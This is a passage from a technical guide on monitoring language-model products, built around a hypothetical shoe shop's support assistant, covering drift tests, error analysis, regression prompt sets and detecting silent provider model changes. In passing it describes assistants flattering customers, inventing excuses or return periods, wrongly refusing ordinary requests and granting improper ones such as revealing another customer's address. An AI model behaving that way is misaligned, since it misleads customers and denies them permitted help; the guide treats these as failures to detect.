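The pay-later model outputs a single number, such as a 7% risk of default, while the assistant outputs a paragraph, which can be wrong in more ways. The preface to *Evals for AI Engineers* (Shankar and Husain, 2026) mentions responses that are accurate but inappropriate, persuasive but incorrect, or complete except for one part of the question. None of these causes a software error. *Observability for LLMs* (Munaf, 2026), a talk by a reliability engineer at TikTok, points out that a request can return a success code even when the response is "wrong, unsafe, or useless".

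To run a drift test on replies, an engineer first has to turn each one into a number or category, for example by counting its words. That choice determines which changes the test can detect. A test based on word counts won't detect that replies have become ruder if their lengths stay the same.

The assumption does hold for parts of the assistant. A refund request to a tool contains an order number and an amount, and the rules and statistics for ordinary features work on both. The shop can require that a refund not exceed the order's price and can calculate the PSI of refund amounts. Yan and colleagues advise making a model return output in a fixed format whenever another program will use it. A fixed format also makes the output easier to monitor. Some products built on language models return only a category. Voiceflow's task was of this kind, so the company could score the model like any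 other classifier.

### When there is no single right answer

A program can check some of the assistant's replies against facts. If the assistant tells a customer that her order has shipped, the program can look up the order in the shop's database. *AI Evals*, a list of questions and answers by Husain and Shankar, gives the example of an assistant that cancels orders, which should choose the correct order and tell the customer only after the cancellation has succeeded. Both conditions are easy to check, and the results are available within seconds, while the pay-later company waits six weeks for its results.

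Other messages have no single right answer. If a customer writes that her boots are late and the wedding is tomorrow, many replies could be good, and the shop may not know what it wants until it has seen some. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar describe a support assistant that passes refunds to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer might realize how frustrating this process is for customers only after reading several conversations. They call this change in standards *criteria drift*.

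Criteria drift makes any chart of quality over time hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of replies in March and 80% in May. The assistant may have got worse, or the reviewer may have become stricter. Mixing some undated March replies into the May sample would show which happened.

Customers' reactions are a possible substitute for labels. Huyen (2024) writes in *AI Engineering* that conversation makes it easier for users to give feedback but harder for developers to extract signals from it. A customer who says "no, the brown ones" has corrected the assistant, but a program has to recognize this as a correction. Strick van Linschoten (2025), in *AI Engineering Architecture and User Feedback*, reading notes on the book's last chapter, lists other signals, such as ending a conversation early or asking for a new response, and warns that people are more likely to report bad experiences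 than good ones. Customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to report it.

### No training data to compare with

The pay-later dashboard compares live orders with the orders in the training data. The shoe shop doesn't have the provider's training data, which would be a poor reference anyway. Questions about boots would differ greatly from such a huge and varied collection of text on the first day, and just as much a year later.

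Yan and colleagues suggest replacing training-serving skew with *development-prod skew*, a difference between the examples a team used to test its product and what the product receives in live use. They distinguish differences in form, such as typing errors or inconsistent capital letters, from differences in meaning. If customers make a lot of typing errors, the test examples should contain them too. A team could also compare current traffic with an earlier period of live traffic that staff have read and found acceptable.

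An alarm means something different with the new reference. An unfamiliar order is risky for the pay-later model because the model had few similar examples to learn from. A language model has learned from text on nearly every subject, so it may answer an unfamiliar question very well, but it can't have learned the shop's own rules. When the shop starts selling gift cards, the model can write fluently about them, but it may invent an expiry date if no help page covers them.

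For the assistant, a question that no help page covers is the closest equivalent to an input far from the training data. Huyen has compared retrieving documents for a language model to designing features for an older model, which also suggests monitoring retrieval. Munaf recommends tracking how often a search returns nothing. If the search uses embeddings, this normally works only when an engineer has set a minimum similarity, because otherwise the search returns the closest passages it has, however irrelevant they are.

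### Repairs without retraining

The shop can't retrain the provider's model, although some providers let customers fine-tune a copy. The shop can still edit the prompt, correct a help page, repair a tool, block certain replies, send questions on some topics to staff or switch to another model.

A language model that reads the shop's help pages can adapt to changed facts more easily than a conventional model. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, that is concept drift. A conventional model would need new labelled examples and another training run. With the language model, somebody edits one help page, and the next reply can be correct. Huyen describes supplying current information in this way as a form of continual learning.

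Help pages can't correct a change in the model's manner. If a new version begins to flatter customers or invent excuses for late parcels, the shop can add an instruction against it, but the instruction may also affect replies that were fine. Yan and colleagues repeat an old warning from machine learning that "changing anything changes everything". Even one new sentence in the prompt therefore needs the same tests as a new model.

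Some deployers avoid part of the problem by running a model with published weights on their own computers. The model then stays fixed until they change it, and they can retrain it. But its outputs are still text, and the developer may not have published the training data.

### What can change in the assistant

The table lists six things that can change the assistant's replies, with a signal for each.

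| What changes | Example | Signal that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' requests | A courier strike brings in questions about late parcels | Mix of topics; length of messages; searches that find no relevant page |
| The shop's prompt | Someone adds an instruction to keep replies short | Prompt version stored with each conversation |
| Retrieved documents | An old returns page comes back online | Identity and date of each page used |
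| Tools | The order lookup starts to time out | Share of tool calls that succeed; checks on the format of results |
| Serving software | A memory shortage leaves room for fewer passages | Number of passages per request; share of replies cut off |
| The model | The provider releases a more cautious version | Model version stored with each conversation; replies to a fixed set of prompts |

Only the first row describes data drift in the usual sense. The shop controls three of the others, so its engineers could explain many alarms faster with a change log than with a statistical test. Munaf recommends storing the model, the provider, the prompt version and the identity of each retrieved document with every request. If the shop changes only one of these at a time, its engineers can trace a change in the replies to its likely cause.

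*Serving software*, which passes requests to a model and returns its output, can lower quality without causing an error. In an example from Munaf's talk, a system's graphics processors run short of memory, so fewer documents fit into each request and more replies stop at a length limit. Quality falls and complaints rise, but the error rate stays normal and the system is only slightly slower. The shoe shop can't see the memory on its provider's machines, but it can count the passages in each request and record the *finish reason*, a label for why the model stopped writing.

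Some changes affect two parts that have to match. *Observability for Generative AI* (2025), an essay by an engineer who works on the monitoring product Pydantic Logfire, describes a mismatch in retrieval. The search compares the embedding of a customer's question with stored embeddings of the help pages. If the shop updates the network that creates the embeddings but doesn't recalculate the stored ones, the comparison no longer works properly and the search finds worse passages, even though every page is correct and the language model hasn't changed. Recording the versions of the network and the stored embeddings would reveal the fault.

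Deployers sometimes save money by storing replies and reusing them for similar questions. After the change in the return period, customers could keep getting a stored reply that gives the old period of 30 days, even if someone has corrected the help page. Monitoring the model would not detect this, because the model never receives the question.

### What the newer books teach

The newer books vary widely in how far they account for these differences. *LLM Engineer's Handbook* (Labonne, Iusztin and Vesa, 2024) keeps the older account in an appendix on MLOps principles. In that account, production data may differ from training data, so the model degrades, and monitoring sets off an alarm that leads to retraining. This suits readers who follow the chapters on fine-tuning and so have their own model, but the shoe shop's engineers would have no way to respond to the alarm.

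Other publishers still teach the older procedure for the models it was designed for. Manning's chapter *Monitoring and explainability*, whose examples are an object detector and a film recommender, divides monitoring into service health and data drift. One chapter of an O'Reilly book covers monitoring for batch systems, real-time systems and systems that use a language model. All three depend on good logs, which engineers use to monitor features in the first two and to study errors in the third.

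Huyen changed her approach more. *AI Engineering* is about building products with models that are already available, so many of its readers will never train one. In *Evaluation Methodology*, the first of the book's two chapters on evaluation, she tells readers to identify where a system is likely to fail and design the evaluation around those places. Kästner teaches something similar about planning for mistakes. According to Strick van Linschoten, the book's last chapter lists prompts, user behaviour and the model as sources of drift. In *Designing Machine Learning Systems*, Huyen had classified drift by which probability changes. The new list is less exact, but engineers can use it to decide where to look for drift.

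Huyen's other advice from 2024 repeats much of the earlier book. She still wants engineers to log everything and to be able to break down each measure by user, software release and time, and she now adds prompt version. The measures are mostly new. They include how often a model returns an empty or badly formatted reply, how often it invents facts, and how long the questions and replies are. She also recommends reading some live conversations every day.

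Yan and colleagues also recommend daily reading and suggest making it part of the on-call engineer's duties. All six look at inputs and outputs for several hours a week. When they find a new kind of failure, they write an automated check for it.

Shankar, who led the Berkeley interviews with machine learning engineers, and Husain wrote a book centered on this practice, which O'Reilly published in October 2026. The book teaches readers to find failures by studying examples, write checks for them, and monitor the live product for *regressions*, things that used to work and no longer do. An early contents list has chapters on error analysis, automated evaluators and continuous human review, but none named after drift.

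Husain and Shankar's central method is *error analysis*. In *AI Evals*, they recommend starting with about 100 varied conversations, including the searches and tool calls behind each reply. Someone who understands the customers reads at least the first 30 and notes anything that went wrong, whether or not the model caused it. The reviewer groups the notes into categories, counts them, and keeps reviewing conversations until no new kinds of failure appear. The team decides what to measure only after this review. For the shoe shop, it might count replies that promise a refund the policy doesn't allow.

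Error analysis starts with things that matter and looks for a way to count them, whereas a drift dashboard starts with numbers that are easy to collect, and the engineer has to find out later whether a change in them matters. Error analysis also takes much more human effort. Husain and Shankar say they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. Their advice is based on experience with more than 35 products, not on experiments that compare teams, and they also teach a course on the subject.

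### Four measurements carried over from older dashboards

Engineers can still run ordinary drift tests on the length of the assistant's replies, the mix of topics, the share of refusals and the embeddings of the text. These measurements take little compute and need no labels.

#### Length

A sudden drop in the length of replies can mean that the serving software is cutting them off, and a sudden rise may mean that a new model version writes more. Huyen recommends investigating if customers' messages suddenly get shorter. The website may have started to drop the second half of each message.

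With 2,000 replies a day, however, a significance test will flag trivial changes. If reply length typically varies by 40 words around the average, a difference of three words between two days' averages is significant at the 5% level. The shop would do better to flag only changes large enough to matter, such as 20%.

#### Topic mix

The shop can learn what its customers need from a rise in questions about late parcels, and the rise can explain why other measurements have moved. But the shop can't use it to check whether the answers are right. The shop also needs a program to sort messages by topic. If that program uses a hosted language model, the provider can change the model, and the topic chart will show a shift even though customers' questions haven't changed.

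Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 on 1 March. The legal team updates the terms of sale, but nobody updates the help page that the assistant uses. Customers ask the same questions as in February, and the assistant still tells them they have 30 days to return their shoes. As in the San Francisco apartment example, the inputs are the same but the correct answer has changed. If 8% of conversations are about return deadlines, the assistant gives 160 wrong answers a day. The topics, reply lengths, embeddings and refusal rate all stay the same.

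The first complaints might come in the third week of March, when the shop refuses to take back shoes that a customer has had for 20 days. A simple check that compares the number of days in each reply with the current policy would catch the mistake on the first day. Reading a random sample of 30 conversations could also catch it. The sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one wrong answer, but only a reader who knew about the new policy would notice the mistake.

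#### Refusal rate

A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines to do what the customer asked. Latitude, a company that makes tools for language model products, recommends tracking the share of refusals, along with changes in the inputs, the quality of outputs, speed, cost and the success of tool calls. The share of refusals comes closest of the four measurements to measuring the model's behaviour, and a sharp rise justifies an alarm.

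The refusal rate can stay steady even when the assistant's behavior changes seriously. Suppose that 100 of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations contain requests that the assistant should refuse, such as a request for another customer's address. At first it refuses 90 of these and wrongly refuses 10 ordinary requests, so the refusal rate is 5%. After an update it refuses only 40 of the improper requests and wrongly refuses 60 ordinary ones. The rate is still 5%, but the assistant now grants 60 improper requests a day instead of 10.

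The count also depends on how the shop recognizes a refusal. A program that searches for "I can't help with that" will miss a new version's politer wording, such as "Our team would be the best people to ask", so the chart would show fewer refusals even though there may be more.

#### Embeddings

Embeddings can reveal a new subject that nobody thought to put on the list of topics. Yan and colleagues suggest clustering embeddings to find changes in what users discuss. Someone then has to read a few messages from each new cluster, but clustering is a good way to choose which messages to read.

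Embeddings are much less reliable as an alarm, because they also respond to changes that don't affect the answers. Suppose the shop releases a new phone app that adds "Sent from the app" to the start of every message. Every embedding moves a little in the same direction, and a drift test detects a strong shift, but the assistant answers as well as before. Mohandas's test with "UNK" set off an alarm in the same way.

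Embeddings are also poor at separating good replies from bad ones. In *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, Yan reports that similarity scores for good and bad outputs were too close together to set a useful threshold. The shoe shop's wrong answer shows why, since "30 days" and "14 days" differ by one number in an otherwise identical sentence. In *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), Husain and Shankar describe an assistant for estate agents that suggests viewings at unavailable times. Measures of similarity or length won't catch this, but a short program that checks the calendar will. They recommend similarity scores for testing a search, where the aim is to find text close to the question.

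### How much is new

In the annotated talk *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain argues that "The names changed, the work did not." Reading conversations and sorting the failures is exploratory data analysis, collecting realistic test cases is experimental design, and checking whether a product works in live use is what machine learning engineers have always done. In a talk for AI Engineer, one of the six practitioners similarly said that the same loop of gradual improvement was at the core of MLOps.

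The publisher of *LLMOps* (Aryan, 2025) takes the opposite view, claiming in its description of the book that traditional MLOps "completely falls apart" with generative AI and "monitoring breaks". That description is advertising, and the book's contents list is less dramatic. It includes a section on why the field needs a new framework, but the book's four goals are reliability, scalability, robustness and security, which would suit any online service.

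Husain has endorsed both positions. In their preface, he and Shankar call the evaluation of language model products "fundamentally different" even from traditional machine learning validation. The two positions are compatible if they refer to different tasks. A data scientist already knows how to compare an automatic grader with human judgments. But with language models, someone also has to decide what a good reply is, and that standard changes as people read more replies. Such decisions were a much smaller part of the job when the labels were "paid" and "did not pay".

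*Observability for Generative AI* also takes a middle position. It first says that monitoring generative AI really is different, then concedes that much of it consists of familiar logs and measurements with "a new twist". Tasks like tracking costs or recording each step of a request differ only in degree. The difference is more fundamental for the comparison with training data and for retraining, because the shoe shop can do neither.

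The older teaching on expectations, complete records, breakdowns by group, canary releases and returning to an earlier version is as useful for the assistant as for the pay-later model. The drift test and the retraining run most need replacing, and they are also the parts that monitoring companies have found easiest to automate. An engineer who learned monitoring from a vendor's dashboard will probably have more to relearn than one who learned it from Huyen's or Kästner's chapters on failure.

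## Checking whether the provider's model has changed

The shoe shop can't inspect the weights behind its assistant, but it can send the model the same requests every week and compare the answers. This takes some care, because a model's name doesn't always refer to one set of weights, and even an unchanged model answers differently from one run to the next.

### What a model's name guarantees

A *dated version*, or snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one set of weights. An *alias*, such as gpt-5, refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends, and the provider can point it at a new one. A shop that requests a model by its alias can therefore get a different model without changing its own code.

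Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine providers tell the public about such changes.

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Documents a name that deployers can pin | 5 |
| Lists the version that each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the live model is the one in its safety report | 0 |

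The release notes mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four providers (the paper's text and its scores differ) also describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The counts cover only what providers disclose, so they don't measure how often providers change a model without telling anyone.

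A deployer has to read the documentation to find out whether the model name it is using is a fixed version or an alias. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, for example, Anthropic's fixed versions have had names without dates, so they look like aliases.

Replies can also change when the model version is pinned. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own service runs them without it. Bugs in the serving software can also affect replies. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, one of which sent up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Deployers had changed nothing, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

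### A regression prompt set

A *regression prompt set* is a fixed list of prompts that a team reruns to see whether the answers have changed. The shoe shop could build one from real conversations, with personal details removed. For each prompt, it should also save the standing instructions, help-page passages and tool results that the model originally received. If the shop searched its help pages afresh on every run, an edited page could change the answers even if the model had not changed.

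The shop runs the set on a schedule, perhaps once a week, and saves each full reply with the date, the settings and the model name that the provider returned. A short program or a member of staff marks each reply right or wrong. If the shop later changes what counts as right, it can mark all the saved replies, old and new, again by the same standard.

Suppose the set has 500 prompts, and this week's results compare with last month's as follows. (The figures are invented.)

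| | Right this week | Wrong this week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right last month | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| Wrong last month | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

Accuracy has fallen by only three points, from 88% to 85%, but 65 prompts (13%) have a different outcome. A chart of accuracy would hide most of this change, because the 25 improvements cancel out 25 of the 40 new mistakes.

The shop can use *McNemar's test* to judge whether the fall could be due to chance. This paired test uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If accuracy were the same as before, each of those 65 prompts would be equally likely to have moved in either direction, like a coin toss. Sixty-five tosses give a split of 40 to 25, or a more uneven one, about 8% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result is inconclusive.

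Accuracy may still have changed. On requests like these, the figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about six points to no fall. If the true rates are the ones in the table, the shop would need about 1,100 prompts for an 80% chance of a clear result. Pairing already helps. A test that treated the two runs as unrelated samples would ignore that both used the same prompts, and would put the probability at about 16% instead of 8%.

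The shop can learn more by reading the 40 new mistakes, which might take an hour. Suppose 15 of them are about refunds, while only one of the 25 improvements is. A split of 15 to 1 would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the shop had chosen to check refunds in advance, but it noticed the split only after looking through all the topics, and with enough topics one will usually look bad by chance. The shop should confirm the problem with new refund prompts before acting.

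### How often an unchanged model disagrees with itself

A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of words. Even at a temperature of zero, hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

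A prompt therefore has some probability of getting a right answer, and a single run is only one sample. If an unchanged model answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time, two runs will give one right answer and one wrong answer 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If an update lowers that probability from 90% to 40%, one run before and one after will go from right to wrong only 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). With ten runs before the update and ten after, the shop would see about nine right answers before and four after, which is much harder to miss.

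Ten runs of 500 prompts make 5,000 requests, more than twice the shop's daily traffic of 2,000 conversations. If the shop can't afford that, it should generally spend its budget on more prompts to measure average accuracy, or on more repeats to find which prompts' results have changed.

The shop should at least run the whole set twice on a version that it believes hasn't changed, to measure how often the model's outcomes differ anyway. The two runs should be some days apart, so that they include the normal variation in the provider's load and hardware. Suppose 20 of the 500 prompts have different outcomes in those two runs, while 65 differed in the comparison with last month. That is far more than chance would explain, so the shop can be confident that something has changed, though it can't yet tell whether accuracy has fallen.

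### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. These models are long out of date, but the study and the argument over it show how hard it is to interpret a changed score. The table gives some of the GPT-4 results.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
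| Code that passes its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes after removing text that isn't code | 52% | 70% |
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion questions that the model answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions that the model answered | 21% | 5% |

The medical questions resemble the shoe shop's example, in that accuracy fell by only about four points but 12.2% of the answers changed. For GPT-3.5, the researchers also ran each version twice on the opinion questions. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, but they differed between the two versions on 27%. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the versions.

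The fall in GPT-4's working code from 52% to 10% comes from a test of 50 easy programming problems. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which make the code easier to read in a chat window but stop it from running.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that readers were mistaking a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. The study originally checked whether the code ran, not whether it was correct, so the extra formatting lowered GPT-4's score. The mathematics test used only prime numbers, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite".

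Chen, Zaharia and Zou replied with a revised paper that adds GPT-4's score for code without the extra text. That score rose from 52% to 70%, and by including it they largely concede that GPT-4 had not become worse at programming. They still call the formatting a problematic change, because the prompt asked for "the code only".

The revised paper also adds 500 composite numbers, and on this mixed test GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The seeming contradiction with Narayanan and Kapoor may come from the choice of composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The last digit is enough to rule out an even number as prime, so the 84% doesn't show that the March version could test for primes in general.

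GPT-4's behaviour had still changed. The prompt asked it to reason step by step, but its average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June. The June version skipped the steps and answered almost every question with "composite".

Formatting can also make a model seem to improve. One task used a program that searched Wikipedia and required GPT-4 to reply in a fixed format. The share of correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the program had rejected some correct answers from the March version for breaking the format.

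Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changes like these can break a product even if the model has lost no ability. Zou likewise told Fortune (2023) that the paper's main message was that such drift happens and that people need to monitor for it. A deployer can avoid confusing a change in format with a loss of ability by scoring each reply's format and content separately. If the shoe shop's format score drops but its content score doesn't, the shop can probably fix the problem with a few lines of code.

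The researchers deliberately compared two versions that OpenAI had released under different names, so the study isn't evidence of secret updates, though people often cite it that way. Chishti and colleagues, for example, write that the fall from 52% to 10% came "without any version change".

### Testing an upgrade before adopting it

Providers eventually retire pinned versions, so a deployer can delay an upgrade but can't avoid it. Voiceflow, whose customers use its software to build chat assistants, published its own account in March 2024 of the GPT-3.5 upgrade that made it worse at sorting messages by intent. One customer's version was close to retirement, so Voiceflow switched the customer to a later one, noticed that performance had fallen sharply, and switched back. It ran its benchmark on both versions only after switching back, and found the loss of about 10%.

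Voiceflow recovered the lost performance by changing the prompt. It rewrote the opening line, described each option as an action instead of an intent, and added an example of a message that fitted none of them. The new prompt worked better with most of the recent versions but worse with the earliest ones. A prompt tuned on one model is therefore not a neutral test of the next. The old prompt didn't suit the new model, but the recovery suggests that the new model could do the task.

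Voiceflow reports that accuracy varied by only 0.3 to 0.7 points (one standard deviation) over five runs. This spread reflects the model's randomness but not the choice of test messages. With about 200 messages in the final test, a different selection could easily have moved accuracy by two or three points. Neither source of variation easily explains a 10% loss. But the result comes from one customer's task, and Voiceflow chose to publish it, so it can't show how often upgrades cause a loss this large.

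Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure that would have caught the problem earlier. The deployer first lists the requirements for the model and sets a threshold for each. It then groups its test prompts by risk, runs every prompt several times and blocks the upgrade if any group misses its threshold. In their example of an assistant that writes software, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security check.

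Separate thresholds are a good idea, but a threshold of zero failures is hard to check. If 100 outputs contain no security faults, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The researchers tried the procedure on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times by hand through the website. Login and database functions were mostly stable across models. Tasks with structured output varied more, and one model wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The researchers take this as a sign of a silent change in the provider's systems, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain it just as well. The experiment shows that a small team can carry out the procedure, but it doesn't measure how many bad upgrades the procedure would stop.

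An upgrade that passes can then go to a small share of customers in a canary release.

### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

Several companies may offer the same model, each through its own *endpoint*, the address to which a deployer's software sends requests. A company might store the model's weights with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. This is called *quantization*, and it can change the model's answers.

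*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies a drift test to replies. It compares a window of replies from a trusted copy of the model with a window of replies from the endpoint, using the same prompts and settings for both. The test uses MMD, the distance that Mohandas applied to embeddings, and measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same *token* (a word or piece of a word). If replies from different windows match less often than replies from the same window, the endpoint is probably running something different.

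With 25 prompts, ten replies to each and a 5% false alarm rate, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the quantized and watermarked models the researchers tried. (A watermarked model favours certain words so that its owner can recognize the text later.) Even a narrow change to the weights can show up in unrelated text. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model further on programming examples and could often detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages.

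They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per test. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5, a different model. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

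Other researchers have had less success with the same test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time. Since the false alarm rate was also 5%, the test was often no better than chance. Two copies of the same model could also look quite different if they ran on different serving software.

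*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor collects many replies to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the model, scores all the replies, and finds where the endpoint's reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The endpoint receives each prompt only once, which makes the test harder for a dishonest provider to notice.

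*AgentProv* (2026) compares models by the tools they choose instead of by their wording. On nine live endpoints, its test accepted seven as matching the original model, while the rank-based test accepted two and Gao and colleagues' test accepted one. Part of the disagreement comes from hidden instructions that some providers add to every request, which can change the wording of a reply while the weights stay the same.

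The right test depends on what the deployer wants to know. A researcher who needs to confirm that a provider is running the advertised weights should count an alarm caused by hidden instructions as false. The shoe shop should treat the same alarm as real, because its customers get the changed replies.

All these comparisons with a trusted copy need published weights. With a closed model, the shop can only compare the endpoint's current replies with its earlier ones. This can reveal whether the model has changed since those earlier replies, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

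### Log probability tracking

Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could pick. Some providers will return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes very cheaply. The method works as follows:

1. Send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in return.
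2. Record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
3. Repeat this several times, because the values vary slightly even if nothing has changed, and average the results for each token.
4. Do the same later, and calculate the average absolute difference between the old and new averages:

S = average over tokens of |old average − new average|

Suppose the average for "The" falls from −1.20 to −1.35 (a drop in probability from 30% to 26%) and the average for "It" rises from −2.00 to −1.90. With only these two tokens, S is (0.15 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.125. A program then shuffles the old and new measurements, as in Mohandas's test, to see whether a difference this large could be due to chance.

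A single letter is enough because most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights, and so slightly alter these probabilities for any input. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models and found that the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with this method, $146 with Gao and colleagues' test, and $332 with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

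Log probability tracking scored 0.915 at telling altered models from originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The algebra questions scored 0.878, and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. The margins of error for the top two overlap, so the clear advantage of log probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower price.

#### 189 endpoints over four months

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending a request every hour for more than four months, though not to every endpoint for the whole period. They compared each day's measurements with the next day's and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

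Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models. If the 37 endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure were the closed ones, as the published counts suggest, open models changed about once per endpoint per year and closed models about once per endpoint every four years. That difference is still large, but the rate for closed models is based on only three changes. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

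Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

The researchers used strict criteria to avoid false alarms. S had to exceed 1.0, meaning that the probability of a typical token had changed by a factor of about 2.7, and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They probably missed many smaller changes, and some of the changes they detected may have been harmless. At one endpoint, the names of the tokens changed but the probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

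#### When a provider hides the probabilities

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the reply. It looks for inputs for which the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probabilities. At a temperature of zero, an unchanged model might begin half of its replies with one token and half with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can widen the gap enough that every reply begins with the same token.

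For each model, the method uses five of these inputs and sends each one three times. If the model hasn't changed and the ties are even, each input has a 25% chance of giving the same token all three times. The chance that all five inputs do so is about 0.1%.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public release notes confirm one of them, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. None of the 37 earlier cases has evidence this strong, but the other seven changes have no direct confirmation. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

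The inputs have to suit each model, and a team may need to find new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for all models.

### Changed, but for better or worse?

A test based on the model's response to the letter "x" can't show whether the shoe shop's customers are getting worse answers. It would raise the same alarm if the provider had fixed a bug, quantized the model or made it more honest. The size of a change isn't a reliable guide either. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a programming task, the distance between their replies explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences, and a distance doesn't show which endpoint is better.

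The same is true of the 13% of outcomes that changed in the shop's regression set. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose a similar figure for deployed assistants, the share of requests that a new version handles differently, for example by passing the customer to a person instead of answering. They point out that the new version may be handling those requests better, so a change is not in itself a failure. Their figure also misses changes in what an answer contains, such as when the assistant answers a question about returns both before and after an update but gets the deadline wrong the second time.

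Chauvin and colleagues recommend treating an alarm from their cheap test as a reason to investigate further. The shop could run the test every hour, and run its own 500 prompts once a week and whenever the test raises an alarm. The weekly run matters because some changes don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could make replies shorter at busy times by encouraging the model to stop sooner.

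The regression set comes closer to measuring harm, but it counts every mistake equally. If the 40 new mistakes are clumsy sentences and the 25 improvements are refunds that the assistant used to get wrong, the shop should welcome the update despite the three-point fall. If the new mistakes are refunds and the improvements are only in wording, the three-point fall greatly understates the damage. The set also covers only the requests that someone chose to include. When the shop cuts its return period to 14 days, a correct new reply will count as wrong until someone updates both the saved help page and the expected answer.

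## Judging whether live behaviour has got worse

The shoe shop's 500 saved prompts show how the assistant handles requests chosen in advance, but this week's customers may be asking about other things. To find out whether the assistant is serving them worse than last month's customers, someone has to judge a sample of real conversations from each period and compare the share that went wrong.

### From reading to a rate

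The shop could work as follows:

1. Someone who knows the shop's policies reads a batch of real conversations and makes a note wherever something went wrong.
2. The reader sorts the notes into kinds of failure, such as a wrong return period, a refund the policy doesn't allow, or an invented excuse for a late parcel.
3. For each kind, the shop writes a yes-or-no question with examples of both answers. Graders will answer "Does the reply give a return period other than the current one?" more consistently than they will score accuracy from 1 to 10.
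4. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, answers these questions for a random sample of conversations.
5. People grade some of the same conversations without seeing the grader's answers.
6. The shop charts the rate of each failure, with its margin of error.

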